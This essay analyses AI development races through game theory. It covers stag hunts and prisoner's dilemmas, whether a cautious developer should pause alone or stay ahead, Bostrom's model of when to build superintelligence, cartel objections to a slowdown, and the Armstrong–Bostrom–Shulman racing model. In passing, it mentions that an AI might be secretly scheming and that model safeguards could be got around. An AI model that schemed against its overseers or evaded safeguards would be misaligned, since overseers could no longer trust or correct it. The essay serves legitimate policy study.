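Grace's friends made a different case for racing. They told her that a rival would probably have worse values, and that even a small chance of survival made it important who won. Grace responded with a spreadsheet in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one example, the rival puts all its effort into speed, and an unsafe AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. A developer that works only on safety has no chance of finishing first, but half of its safety work also protects the rival's AI. Working only on safety is still the developer's best choice, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more than a chance of winning. Grace acknowledged that the model had many flaws. Its result depends on rivals using each other's safety research, which her friends doubted they would do.

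### How talk of a race can create one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and governance and that conflict would become more likely, and they looked for descriptions that would encourage collaboration instead. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, connected the problem to the Thomas theorem, the sociological principle that a belief can become real through its consequences.

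The stag hunt shows how this could happen. At risks of 20 and 25 per cent, a government that puts the chance of its rival holding back at 40 per cent should hold back too. If speeches and newspaper advertisements persuade it that the chance is only 30 per cent, it should build. Its rival then has good reason to build as well, and both governments can say that events proved them right. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same speeches would change nothing, because both sides would already be building.

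Chinese policy may be less focused on a race than American talk suggests. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), the Chinese government's main AI plan does not mention artificial general intelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. Rendall and colleagues likewise concluded that China did not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. But some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion.

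Transformer also describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House published an AI plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan's language made things very hard for people arguing for safety rules in China. This is only one person's account, but it suggests how a stag hunt could turn into a race: cautious people on one side lose their best argument because of what the other side says.

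Companies and governments may also be mistaken about their interests. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) describes chess champions playing fiercely at a tournament where all the prizes are for checkers. Their behaviour does not make it a chess tournament. The paper also compares AI developers to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The fact that developers are racing is therefore weak evidence that racing is good for them.

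### What each game requires

In the table's prisoner's dilemma, inspections alone would not stop two rivals from building, because each gains 5 by building, whatever the other does. A penalty worth more than 5 would make holding back the better choice. In a stag hunt, no penalty is needed if each side has enough reason to trust the other. Public statements of shared concern, like the one AI employees signed in July 2026, can help build that trust. Conditional pledges and inspections can provide firmer assurance.

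Katzke and Futerman doubted that any realistic penalty could outweigh a state's fear for its survival, so they put their hopes in verification, which can build trust without changing the payoffs. They argued that verification could be far from perfect because a race would be so much worse than mutual restraint. This holds only if the danger is well above the level at which building alone stops being worthwhile. At risks of 20 and 25 per cent, a side needs to be only one-third sure that its rival will hold back, but at 12 and 17 per cent it needs to be 71 per cent sure.

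Katzke and Futerman were also optimistic that a superintelligence project would be visible because it would need enormous data centres, though they acknowledged that more efficient or widely distributed training could change this. In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic was less confident that secret training could be detected. Inspections can also fail by revealing too much. Katzke and Futerman cited research that attributes the rarity of arms control to the difficulty of proving compliance without exposing military secrets. They thought governments could reduce this problem by keeping the data centres that train the most advanced models separate from those that run military AI.

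If holding back is the best choice for each developer whatever the others do, developers mainly need good information. Grace compared racing to eating sand, which people everywhere avoid without a treaty because they know it would do them no good. Evidence of danger could therefore partly replace an agreement, as long as it reached the people making the decisions and convinced them.

Progress in safety could make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose two rivals are holding back because the risks are 20 and 25 per cent, and new research reduces them to 5 and 10 per cent. Each rival would now gain by building alone, but if both build, each loses 10 on average, compared with nothing when both held back. An agreement that had needed only inspections would now need penalties as well.

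## Whether a cautious developer should stop alone or stay in front

A developer may believe that the race is dangerous and be willing to join a general slowdown, but expect its rivals to carry on. It could stay in front and use its position to make the industry safer. Or it could stop anyway, because others might follow or because it thinks taking part is wrong. In the autumn of 2026 this choice divided people who agreed that the race was dangerous.

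### The race to the top

Dario Amodei and his co-founders started Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could reduce the risk from everyone's AI as well as its own. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei called this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods that a careful company publishes, and they may have to match its practices to compete with it. Amodei stressed that he did not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

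His main example is recruitment. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about that practice. Once a few candidates have done so, he wrote, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

Good recruits are the kind of private benefit that Mancur Olson proposed as a remedy for free riding, and if they are valuable enough, they can make restraint the better choice for a company. Restraint could also last once every company had adopted it, because the first to abandon it would lose recruits to the rest.

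Amodei was describing his own company's influence, but some of its critics partly agree with him. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. This kind of influence should work best for practices that are visible and fairly easy to adopt. A rival can start publishing risk reports without falling behind, but would find it harder to copy a long delay.

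Amodei acknowledged that the leading company can do more to pull the others up, but that by being ahead it also speeds up the whole field. He added that a company in second or third place still has some influence. The race to the top is therefore a better argument for staying in the industry than for leading it.

Amodei continued to reject a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expected great benefits from the technology, and he believed that people could build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he wrote, it would stop. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complained that Amodei asserted this optimism without arguing for it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A few weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had written in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the company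 looks great to anyone who thinks the safety problems are hard but solvable with its methods. If the problems are much harder than that, he thought, the outlook is grim for everyone.

### Plan A and Plan C

The blogger Scott Alexander argued against stopping alone in "Against SURA", posted on the forum LessWrong that autumn. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Alexander used the name for the view that companies worried about AI must stop building it, that their worried employees must quit even if they work on safety, and that a worried country must ban or heavily restrict AI progress. On this view, all of them must act even if their rivals carry on. Alexander complained that its supporters had "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

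Alexander would prefer a global pause, which he calls Plan A. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks Plan A will probably not happen and that many of the futures that turn out well will come from a fallback, Plan C. The label covers everything other than working for a global pause, but Alexander had a particular strategy in mind. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, summarised it in four steps in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026):

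1. The companies most concerned about safety race ahead and widen their lead over the others.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

Plan C needs a lead and people inside the leading companies who care enough about safety to insist on the pause. A company that stops early gives up its lead, and employees who resign in protest are likely to be the people Plan C depends on. Plan A needs public concern, well-informed politicians and technology for verification. Alexander wanted people to work for Plan A while also preparing for Plan C. He thought SURA would ruin Plan C and might even make a global pause less likely.

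In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thought SURA made sense only if some combination of four assumptions were true: that making AI safe is nearly hopeless, at least under Plan C; that racing is wrong in itself; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help bring about a pause. Mowshowitz replied that SURA could be a good idea even if all four were false, because other arguments might support it.

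The economics blogger Nicholas Decker sided with Alexander. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argued that safety costs money and time, which a company can afford only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leading companies paused now, those behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He saw no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he thought a pause now would waste the lead. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker wrote that his views were independent of it.)

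Others thought there was much less time. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) warned that within a couple of years people might be sharing the world with AI agents smarter than any living human. A company saving its lead for the most dangerous period has to recognise when that period begins, which may be soon if Benton is right.

Decker also argued that nobody will ever know for certain that an AI is not secretly scheming, so a pause that waits for certainty would never end. Plan C avoids this problem, but only by making careful companies release their AI when less careful rivals are about to catch up, whether or not it is safe yet.

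### A pause that can end

A company can stop alone temporarily. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) accused Alexander of attacking a weak version of this idea. Irving proposed that one leading company halt all its frontier training, and perhaps its smaller experiments on making AI more capable. The company would move the affected staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if its pause did not lead others to pause.

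Irving's version addresses the complaint that SURA has no plan if the race continues. The company would lose part of its lead, but it would keep its staff and could return to the race. Even if no other company followed, it would have done some extra safety research.

Irving denied that a company's promise to pause only if its rivals do is necessarily easier to obtain than a promise to pause regardless, even though the company would never have to stop alone. To keep the conditional promise, a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and how they would respond, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. Suppose a rival announces that it has stopped training but keeps its data centres running. The rival could be serving customers or secretly training a new model, and a company that had promised to match a real pause would have to decide which.

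A company that pauses first can begin without evidence of what its rivals are doing. It can also define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, then adapt the definition as others join. But the evidence about its rivals becomes ambiguous later. If one rival delays a model by a month and another promises to consider a pause, the company must judge whether those responses count as joining the pause or whether it should resume.

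The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommended a similar sequence for the United States in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The country would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. It would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as possible without letting China win. The group thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

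Mowshowitz thought Alexander's best point was that many good outcomes might come through Plan C, and he accepted it. But he thought the two sides were closer in practice than they seemed, since Alexander also supported campaigning for a global pause. He wrote that extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C and that reasonable ones would probably help it, though he was not sure. He added that the world can prepare for both plans without every person or group preparing for both.

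### A worked example

Suppose a careful developer is six months ahead of a less careful rival. With no extra safety work, the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent. Each month of its lead that the developer spends on safety, just before AI becomes dangerous, lowers that chance by 2 percentage points. If it stays in front and spends all six months this way, the chance falls to 28 per cent. If every developer paused together, the chance would be 10 per cent. These figures are invented, and they measure the danger to everyone, not the company's profits.

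Let f be the chance that the others follow if the developer stops. If it stops for good and nobody follows, its lead is wasted and the risk stays at 40 per cent. The average risk from stopping is therefore

10f + 40(1 − f),

which is below 28 when f is above 40 per cent.

Now suppose the developer tries Irving's limited pause and loses a month and a half of its lead, about as long as the training delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026. If nobody follows, it resumes with a lead of four and a half months and the risk is 31 per cent. The pause is worth trying if 10f + 31(1 − f) is below 28, so f only has to be above about 14 per cent.

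In general, let s be the risk if the developer stays in front, j the risk under a joint pause, and d the amount by which a failed attempt to stop raises the risk above s. Stopping is the better choice when

f > d / (s − j + d).

Whether a developer should stop also depends on how well it would have used its lead. A company under pressure to release its next model might use much of its lead for things other than safety. The table shows how likely other developers must be to stop too before stopping is worthwhile.

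| Reduction in risk per month of lead | Risk if the developer stays in front | Needed for a permanent stop | Needed for a limited pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 37% | 10% | 3% |
| 2 points | 28% | 40% | 14% |
| 4 points | 16% | 80% | 50% |

Someone who trusts the company in front to use its lead well should want strong evidence that others will follow before asking it to stop. But someone who expects it to waste that lead, or thinks a few months could never be enough, should favour a pause even if others probably won't join.

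A shorter lead also strengthens the case for stopping, because the developer gives up less. Amodei wrote that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. CA23 expected Anthropic to end up with less than a month to spend on safety. If each month of lead spent on safety lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, staying in front with a one-month lead lowers it only from 40 to 38 per cent. Even a permanent stop is then the better choice if there is more than a 7 per cent chance that the others will follow.

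Stopping may reduce the lead by less than it appears to. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argued in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced technology to steal. If this effect halved the lead lost during the limited pause, the chance needed in the middle row would fall from 14 to about 8 per cent.

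Safety research done during the pause would help too. If it were half as useful as the same work done later, the chance needed would again be about 8 per cent. If it were just as useful, the developer would lose nothing from a limited pause, since it would only be using part of its lead earlier. The case for waiting therefore depends on safety research becoming more productive as models improve, which was also Amodei's reason for dismissing the 2023 calls for a pause.

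The table leaves out the risk that a leader adds by speeding up the whole field. If this risk were 4 points, a permanent stop in the middle row would be the safer choice once the chance that others would follow exceeded 27 per cent, down from 40.

The table also assumes that there will be no joint pause unless the developer stops first. If there is already a 20 per cent chance of one, a limited pause in the middle row would have to raise that chance to about 31 per cent to be worthwhile. If Alexander is right that stopping alone makes a global pause less likely, the developer should stay in front in every row. The AI Futures Project expected a pause to have the opposite effect by showing that the United States was serious. Much of the dispute is about the chance of a joint pause, which nobody can measure in advance.

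### Whether Plan C differs from ordinary racing

Buterin thought Plan C was ordinary racing in gentler language. He compared it with a technology entrepreneur's openly nationalistic call to win the race. He wrote that the two differed greatly in tone but shared the same reasoning, that powerful AI was dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that the good guys should therefore build it first.

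Buterin argued that Plan C had abandoned an ideal from Alexander's own earlier writing. In an essay from the 2010s, Alexander had called logical debate an asymmetric weapon, because it works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for both. Any company can decide that it is the responsible one and must stay ahead, and its rivals can decide the same. Buterin preferred a form of the Golden Rule, under which people act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same.

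*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander favoured bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice was a pause that included every government, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepted that they might fail to arrange one. If bargaining failed, he opposed pressing the better side to "unilaterally surrender". He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He also supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and stays on Twitter, which he hates, so as not to leave it to bad people.

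Alexander's answer shows that Plan C has a different aim from ordinary racing and includes a step, near the end, that an ordinary racer would not take. Until then, a company following Plan C trains stronger models and protects its lead, just as a company with no intention of pausing would. Its rivals have little reason to believe that it will behave differently later, when its lead is most valuable. A company could show the difference earlier by stating what would make it stop and letting outsiders check.

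Buterin's objection is weaker against a company that can show it is safer. If one developer's methods actually make a catastrophe much less likely, it matters who is ahead, even if every developer believes itself the best. His argument still gives outsiders a reason to distrust a company's own judgement that it is safer.

### Whether a rival's wrongdoing is an excuse

The worked example covers only how the choice affects the total risk. Some critics think it is wrong to build something that might kill everyone, even if a less careful rival would otherwise build it. Mowshowitz does not consider himself a deontologist, someone who believes certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences, but he thought building such a thing looked evil by a deontologist's standards.

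Pace answered Alexander's analogies with his own. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens decides to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it managed to stop the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because a rival is building one and its own people are more upstanding. Pace asks whether an employee should stay, or leave and condemn both companies.

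As these examples show, a careful company's AI could itself cause the catastrophe. Most of Alexander's examples lack this danger. People who vote for the lesser evil, for instance, do not create a second way for the country to be destroyed. Nuclear weapons are a closer match because they also threaten bystanders. However, a country can deter its enemies without ever firing its weapons, while a company following Plan C intends to release its AI.

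Pace's Mexican example also has a weakness, because the government can arrest both groups, whereas a single developer cannot stop its rivals. A government with that much power would be closer to carrying out Plan A. The doomsday company's employee is more like the developer, because leaving would not stop either device.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar dilemma in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job researching them, and a more zealous chemist will take it if he refuses. If only the consequences matter, George should probably accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out an important idea, that each person is specially responsible for what he himself does.

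Scientists have argued before that if they did not build a technology, someone else would. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, found that the reasons given by those who worked on the atomic bomb sounded "eerily similar" to some that AI developers give today. He concluded that if superintelligence is possible, someone will almost certainly build it. If he is right, one person's refusal would not prevent it, but that leaves open whether that person should help.

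Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose work helped make modern AI possible, wrote an open letter on 8 October to his former students and others in the field. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked them to consider whether they wanted to take part in an effort that might be pushing humanity towards the brink. He wrote that he had once played down such warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He did not condemn those who stayed, and he granted that they had information and resources that outsiders lacked, but he thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough.

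Bengio also rejected the claim that the United States must build such AI before China, or that one American company must build it before another. He thought no country or company was prepared to build it safely. If he was right, a careful company's lead would do little to reduce the danger, as in the first row of the table. The people he hoped would leave had an alternative in LawZero, a non-profit he had founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

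An employee's choice differs from a company's because one resignation will rarely reduce a company's lead much, though many resignations from a safety team could weaken the company's resolve to pause later. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher concerned about AI safety, made the opposite move to the one Bengio recommends. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he was leaving a charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI systems, so he could keep working on the problem without working for a developer.

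Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on making their own work as safe as they could. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that important members of staff still at the company publicly supported his warning. Their support suggests that a resignation can draw attention to the danger, and that people can also speak out without leaving.

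## The view that coordinated restraint would do more harm than good

People who favor stopping alone and those who favor staying ahead mostly agree that a joint slowdown would be better than a race. Others think a joint slowdown would be worse, either for their country or for the public.

Mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma hurts the players, but it can benefit people outside the game. When both prisoners confess, the prosecutor gets two convictions, and when a price-fixing agreement collapses, customers pay less.

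Outsiders could also gain when developers break a safety restriction. Suppose that in the earlier example with five developers, each company's testing also costs the public 4 by delaying useful products, but prevents some harm from accidents. If the prevented harm amounts to 10, the public gains 6 from each company's testing, or 30 in total. If it amounts to only 1, the public loses 3 from each company's testing, or 15 in total, and would be better off if the companies stopped. The companies face the same dilemma in both cases, so the dilemma alone does not show whether the public would benefit from their cooperation.

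Critics of a joint slowdown argue that it would give China the lead, delay medicines and other benefits, protect the leading companies from competition, or let those companies write their own rules. They often treat these objections as one, but each depends on different facts.

### Losing the lead to China

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing, President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted it to stay there. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that he accepted the need for some regulation but thought winning would itself help address the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing America's edge would threaten national security.

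Trump soon went further and called the warnings "a hoax" during a live phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as Garekar (2026) described in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He had revoked the previous administration's directive on AI oversight in 2025, and in June 2026 he signed an order that let companies decide whether the government would review their new models. But the same month, the government used export control law to ban two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The administration was evidently willing to restrict a leading American company when it thought a particular model was dangerous.

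At the end of September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The China argument succeeds if Chinese developers would carry on while American ones slowed down, and if the ground they gained would do more harm than the extra safety work would prevent. How much they would gain depends on the length of the slowdown. If American companies were nine months ahead and spent a year working at two-thirds of their normal speed, they would make eight months' progress while their Chinese rivals made twelve, and their lead would fall to five months. After three such years, China would be three months ahead. The American lead would shrink more slowly if, as Lifland and colleagues argued, an American slowdown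 also slowed China.

The argument is therefore much stronger against a long slowdown by democratic countries alone than against a short one. It is weaker still against a slowdown that China joins, since the Americans would keep their lead. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, hoped that Chinese developers would reach the same conclusions about the danger and thought it "should be easy" to cooperate on slowing down.

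*Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media first reacted to Amodei's proposed slowdown by describing it as an American strategy to contain China, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. Trump seems to have had in mind a slowdown that would fall mainly on the United States, and the Chinese media one that would fall mainly on China. The Chinese suspicion had some basis, because Amodei's plan included strict limits on selling AI chips to countries and companies that would not put safety first.

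Not everyone in Trump's circle applied the China argument consistently. David Sacks, the investor who had shaped much of the administration's AI policy, told the companies they were free to slow down and should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". If all the leading companies slowed down voluntarily, China would gain as much as it would from a slowdown required by law.

### What delay would cost

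A slowdown that included China would still postpone any good the technology could do. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure.

Bostrom first compares building superintelligence now with never building it. He supposes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that a safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it gives people an average of 1,400(1 − p) years. That is more than 40 as long as p is below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit drops to 33 per cent.

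A third choice is to slow down and build the technology later, when research has made it safer. The table gives the best waiting time in Bostrom's basic model for several levels of danger and rates of progress.

| Yearly cut in the risk from safety research | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
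| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

When the risk is 20 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. In the model, 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and an immediate launch would have saved four-fifths of them, or 2 per cent of people. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so the best wait is short. When the risk is 50 per cent, the same research lowers it by 5 points a year, and waiting is clearly worthwhile.

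The model probably makes short delays look too costly. It spreads deaths evenly over people's remaining lives, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the people now alive. At that death rate, the year's wait that lowered the danger by 2 points would cost only about 0.6. (The cost would rise as today's population aged.)

Delay would do more harm than good only if superintelligence brought enormous gains soon after its release, and either safety research was slow or the danger was already small. Bostrom considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. Anyone who also cares about the people who would never be born after an extinction has reason to accept a longer wait. A limit on training new models would not stop scientists from using existing ones to look for medicines.

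Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, so a pause of months or a few years just before release is often preferable in his fuller models. Since the leading developer is only a few months ahead, a longer pause would require its competitors to wait too. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

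A pause might also be hard to end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* points to human cloning and to editing genes that children would inherit, where it is unclear whether countries will ever lift their bans. It argues that there is a considerable chance society would, in practice, ban AI indefinitely. Bostrom shares this worry. He adds that a premature pause could leave people unwilling to try again, and that an exemption for national security could move the work into military projects. He also warns that if computer chips kept improving during the pause, progress could be explosive once it ended.

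AI has more money behind it than cloning did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* cites a projection that investment in AI could reach 2.5 per cent of American GDP in 2027. Companies and investors with that much at stake would press hard for a restart. The government lifted its ban on Anthropic's two models within weeks. A permanent worldwide halt would also need enforcement strong enough to stop every country from cheating. People who think China would never keep to a pause therefore have little reason to fear that a pause would end AI everywhere, though they could still fear a permanent halt in their own country.

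### Whether rivals who slow down form a cartel

Companies that agree to produce less usually do so at their customers' expense. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", in which an established company obtains rules that hold back newer ones. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley warned that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. The investor Gavin Baker believed Amodei was sincere, but wrote, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence." Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported similar fears that a slowdown would strengthen the leaders while many others were trying to catch up.

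The leading companies could profit from a slowdown in several ways. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests that expensive safety standards could shut out smaller companies, while limits on chip exports held back Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A $50 million testing programme, for example, would take 0.5 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion a year, but half the revenue of one earning $100 million. The leaders could also use the time to recover what they had spent on their existing models, and a voluntary slowdown might put off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligence.

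On 18 September, four paying users filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). The users claimed that their subscriptions had lost value because the companies had coordinated a slowdown. They did not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

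Critics who argue that a slowdown would harm the public must show that customers or newcomers would lose more than everyone would gain in safety, not just that the leaders would profit. Unlike a victim of price fixing, a subscriber who gets a weaker model may also be safer from accidents. In the example that opened this section, the subscribers are complaining about the 4 that the public loses through delay, but this does not establish whether the harm avoided is worth 1 or 10.

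How much a restriction protects the leading companies depends partly on whom it covers. A six-month pause for everyone leaves the leader's advantage intact, whereas a pause for only the companies with the most capable models lets a competitor six months behind catch up. A limit that applies only above a certain level of capability would therefore protect the leaders less, as would cheaper tests for small companies. For the same reason, the top American companies could lose their lead over China in a slowdown it had not joined, while keeping their lead over smaller American companies bound by the same rules.

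Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubted that AI companies could form a cartel like that of the oil-exporting countries, because technology executives seemed too competitive and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not want to join one. This only partly helps supporters of a slowdown, since the same rivalry could break up an agreement on safety.

Trump and Sacks gave almost opposite reasons for suspicion. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, whereas Sacks thought the rules would protect them. Sacks also accused the companies of fearing lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. If he is right, the threat of liability already gives them a selfish reason to be careful.

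### Who should set the pace

Someone can want much stricter limits on AI and still object to companies setting them. Karpf said Amodei's proposals might be good ideas but pointed out that all of them would benefit Anthropic. He expected the company to revise them whenever they got in its way.

The five-developer example supports his distrust. Each company's testing costs it 3 and brings the five companies a total of 10, so together they would choose to test even if testing harmed the public. If testing cost each company 12, they would agree to skip it, even if each company's tests benefited the public by 50. Companies that set the pace together could choose too much restraint or too little because they don't count the public's gains and losses.

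Karpf also doubted that outside inspectors would correct this. Amodei planned to admit evaluators, whom he compared to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replied that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He predicted that an inspector working alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of their pay would eventually apply for a job there. If the inspectors were paid as well as the staff, the money would come from people invested in the company's success. He thought the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company it audited before Enron collapsed in scandal.

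He preferred public enforcement, and cited Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who suggested that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. His objection is therefore compatible with a pause, a speed limit or compulsory testing, as long as a public authority is in charge.

Karpf's objection counts against voluntary restraint only if public authorities are able and willing to do better, or if the companies' own efforts make public rules less likely. In September 2026 the American government was not willing. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and Trump called the companies' accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Until that changes, refusing voluntary inspections would leave outsiders knowing even less about what the companies are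 doing. But legislators may treat those inspections as a reason not to act. A company can reduce that danger by supporting laws that would bind it to its own promises, including those that would make it lose its lead.

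## What formal models say about when racing reduces safety

Much of the dispute over slowing down is about how developers would respond to one another. A company that fell behind might cut its testing or give up, and a race between two companies might be more or less dangerous than a race among ten. Since 2013, researchers have built mathematical models of these responses.

### A race that the smallest lead decides

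In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

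A team gets 1 if its own AI works safely, 1 − e if a rival's AI works safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins when e is 0, but thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and e is 0.5. If the leader chose total safety, the laggard could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8. The laggard would then get almost 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 from letting the leader win, so it would reduce its safety, and the leader would have to cut its own in response.

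The cuts stop when the laggard no longer gains by overtaking. If the leader's lead is Δ and its safety level is s, the laggard can win only by going below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard stays behind when

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ,

which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. In the example its safety level is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If e were 1, its safety level would be 0.2 and the chance of disaster 80 per cent.

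Teams that dread a catastrophe have a low e. In the earlier stag hunt, victory was worth 10, defeat −10 and catastrophe −100. On Armstrong and his co-authors' scale, those values make e about 0.18, so a leader ahead by 0.2 would take every precaution. But if the two teams were level, Δ would be 0 and neither would take any precautions despite their fear of catastrophe, because the smallest cut in precautions would win the race.

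Armstrong and colleagues calculated the average danger by assuming that each team's capability was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety. The table applies their formulas with μ set to 2.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
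| Each team knows only its own | 19% | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| Every team knows them all | 23% | 42% | 45% | 67% |

In every row, the race is more dangerous with more teams. More knowledge also makes it more dangerous, except in the last two figures for five teams at e = 1, which are almost equal. A team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether cutting corners on safety would change the result, so it is reluctant to take the risk. Weak teams take that risk when teams know only their own capabilities, and close rivals take it when teams know everyone's.

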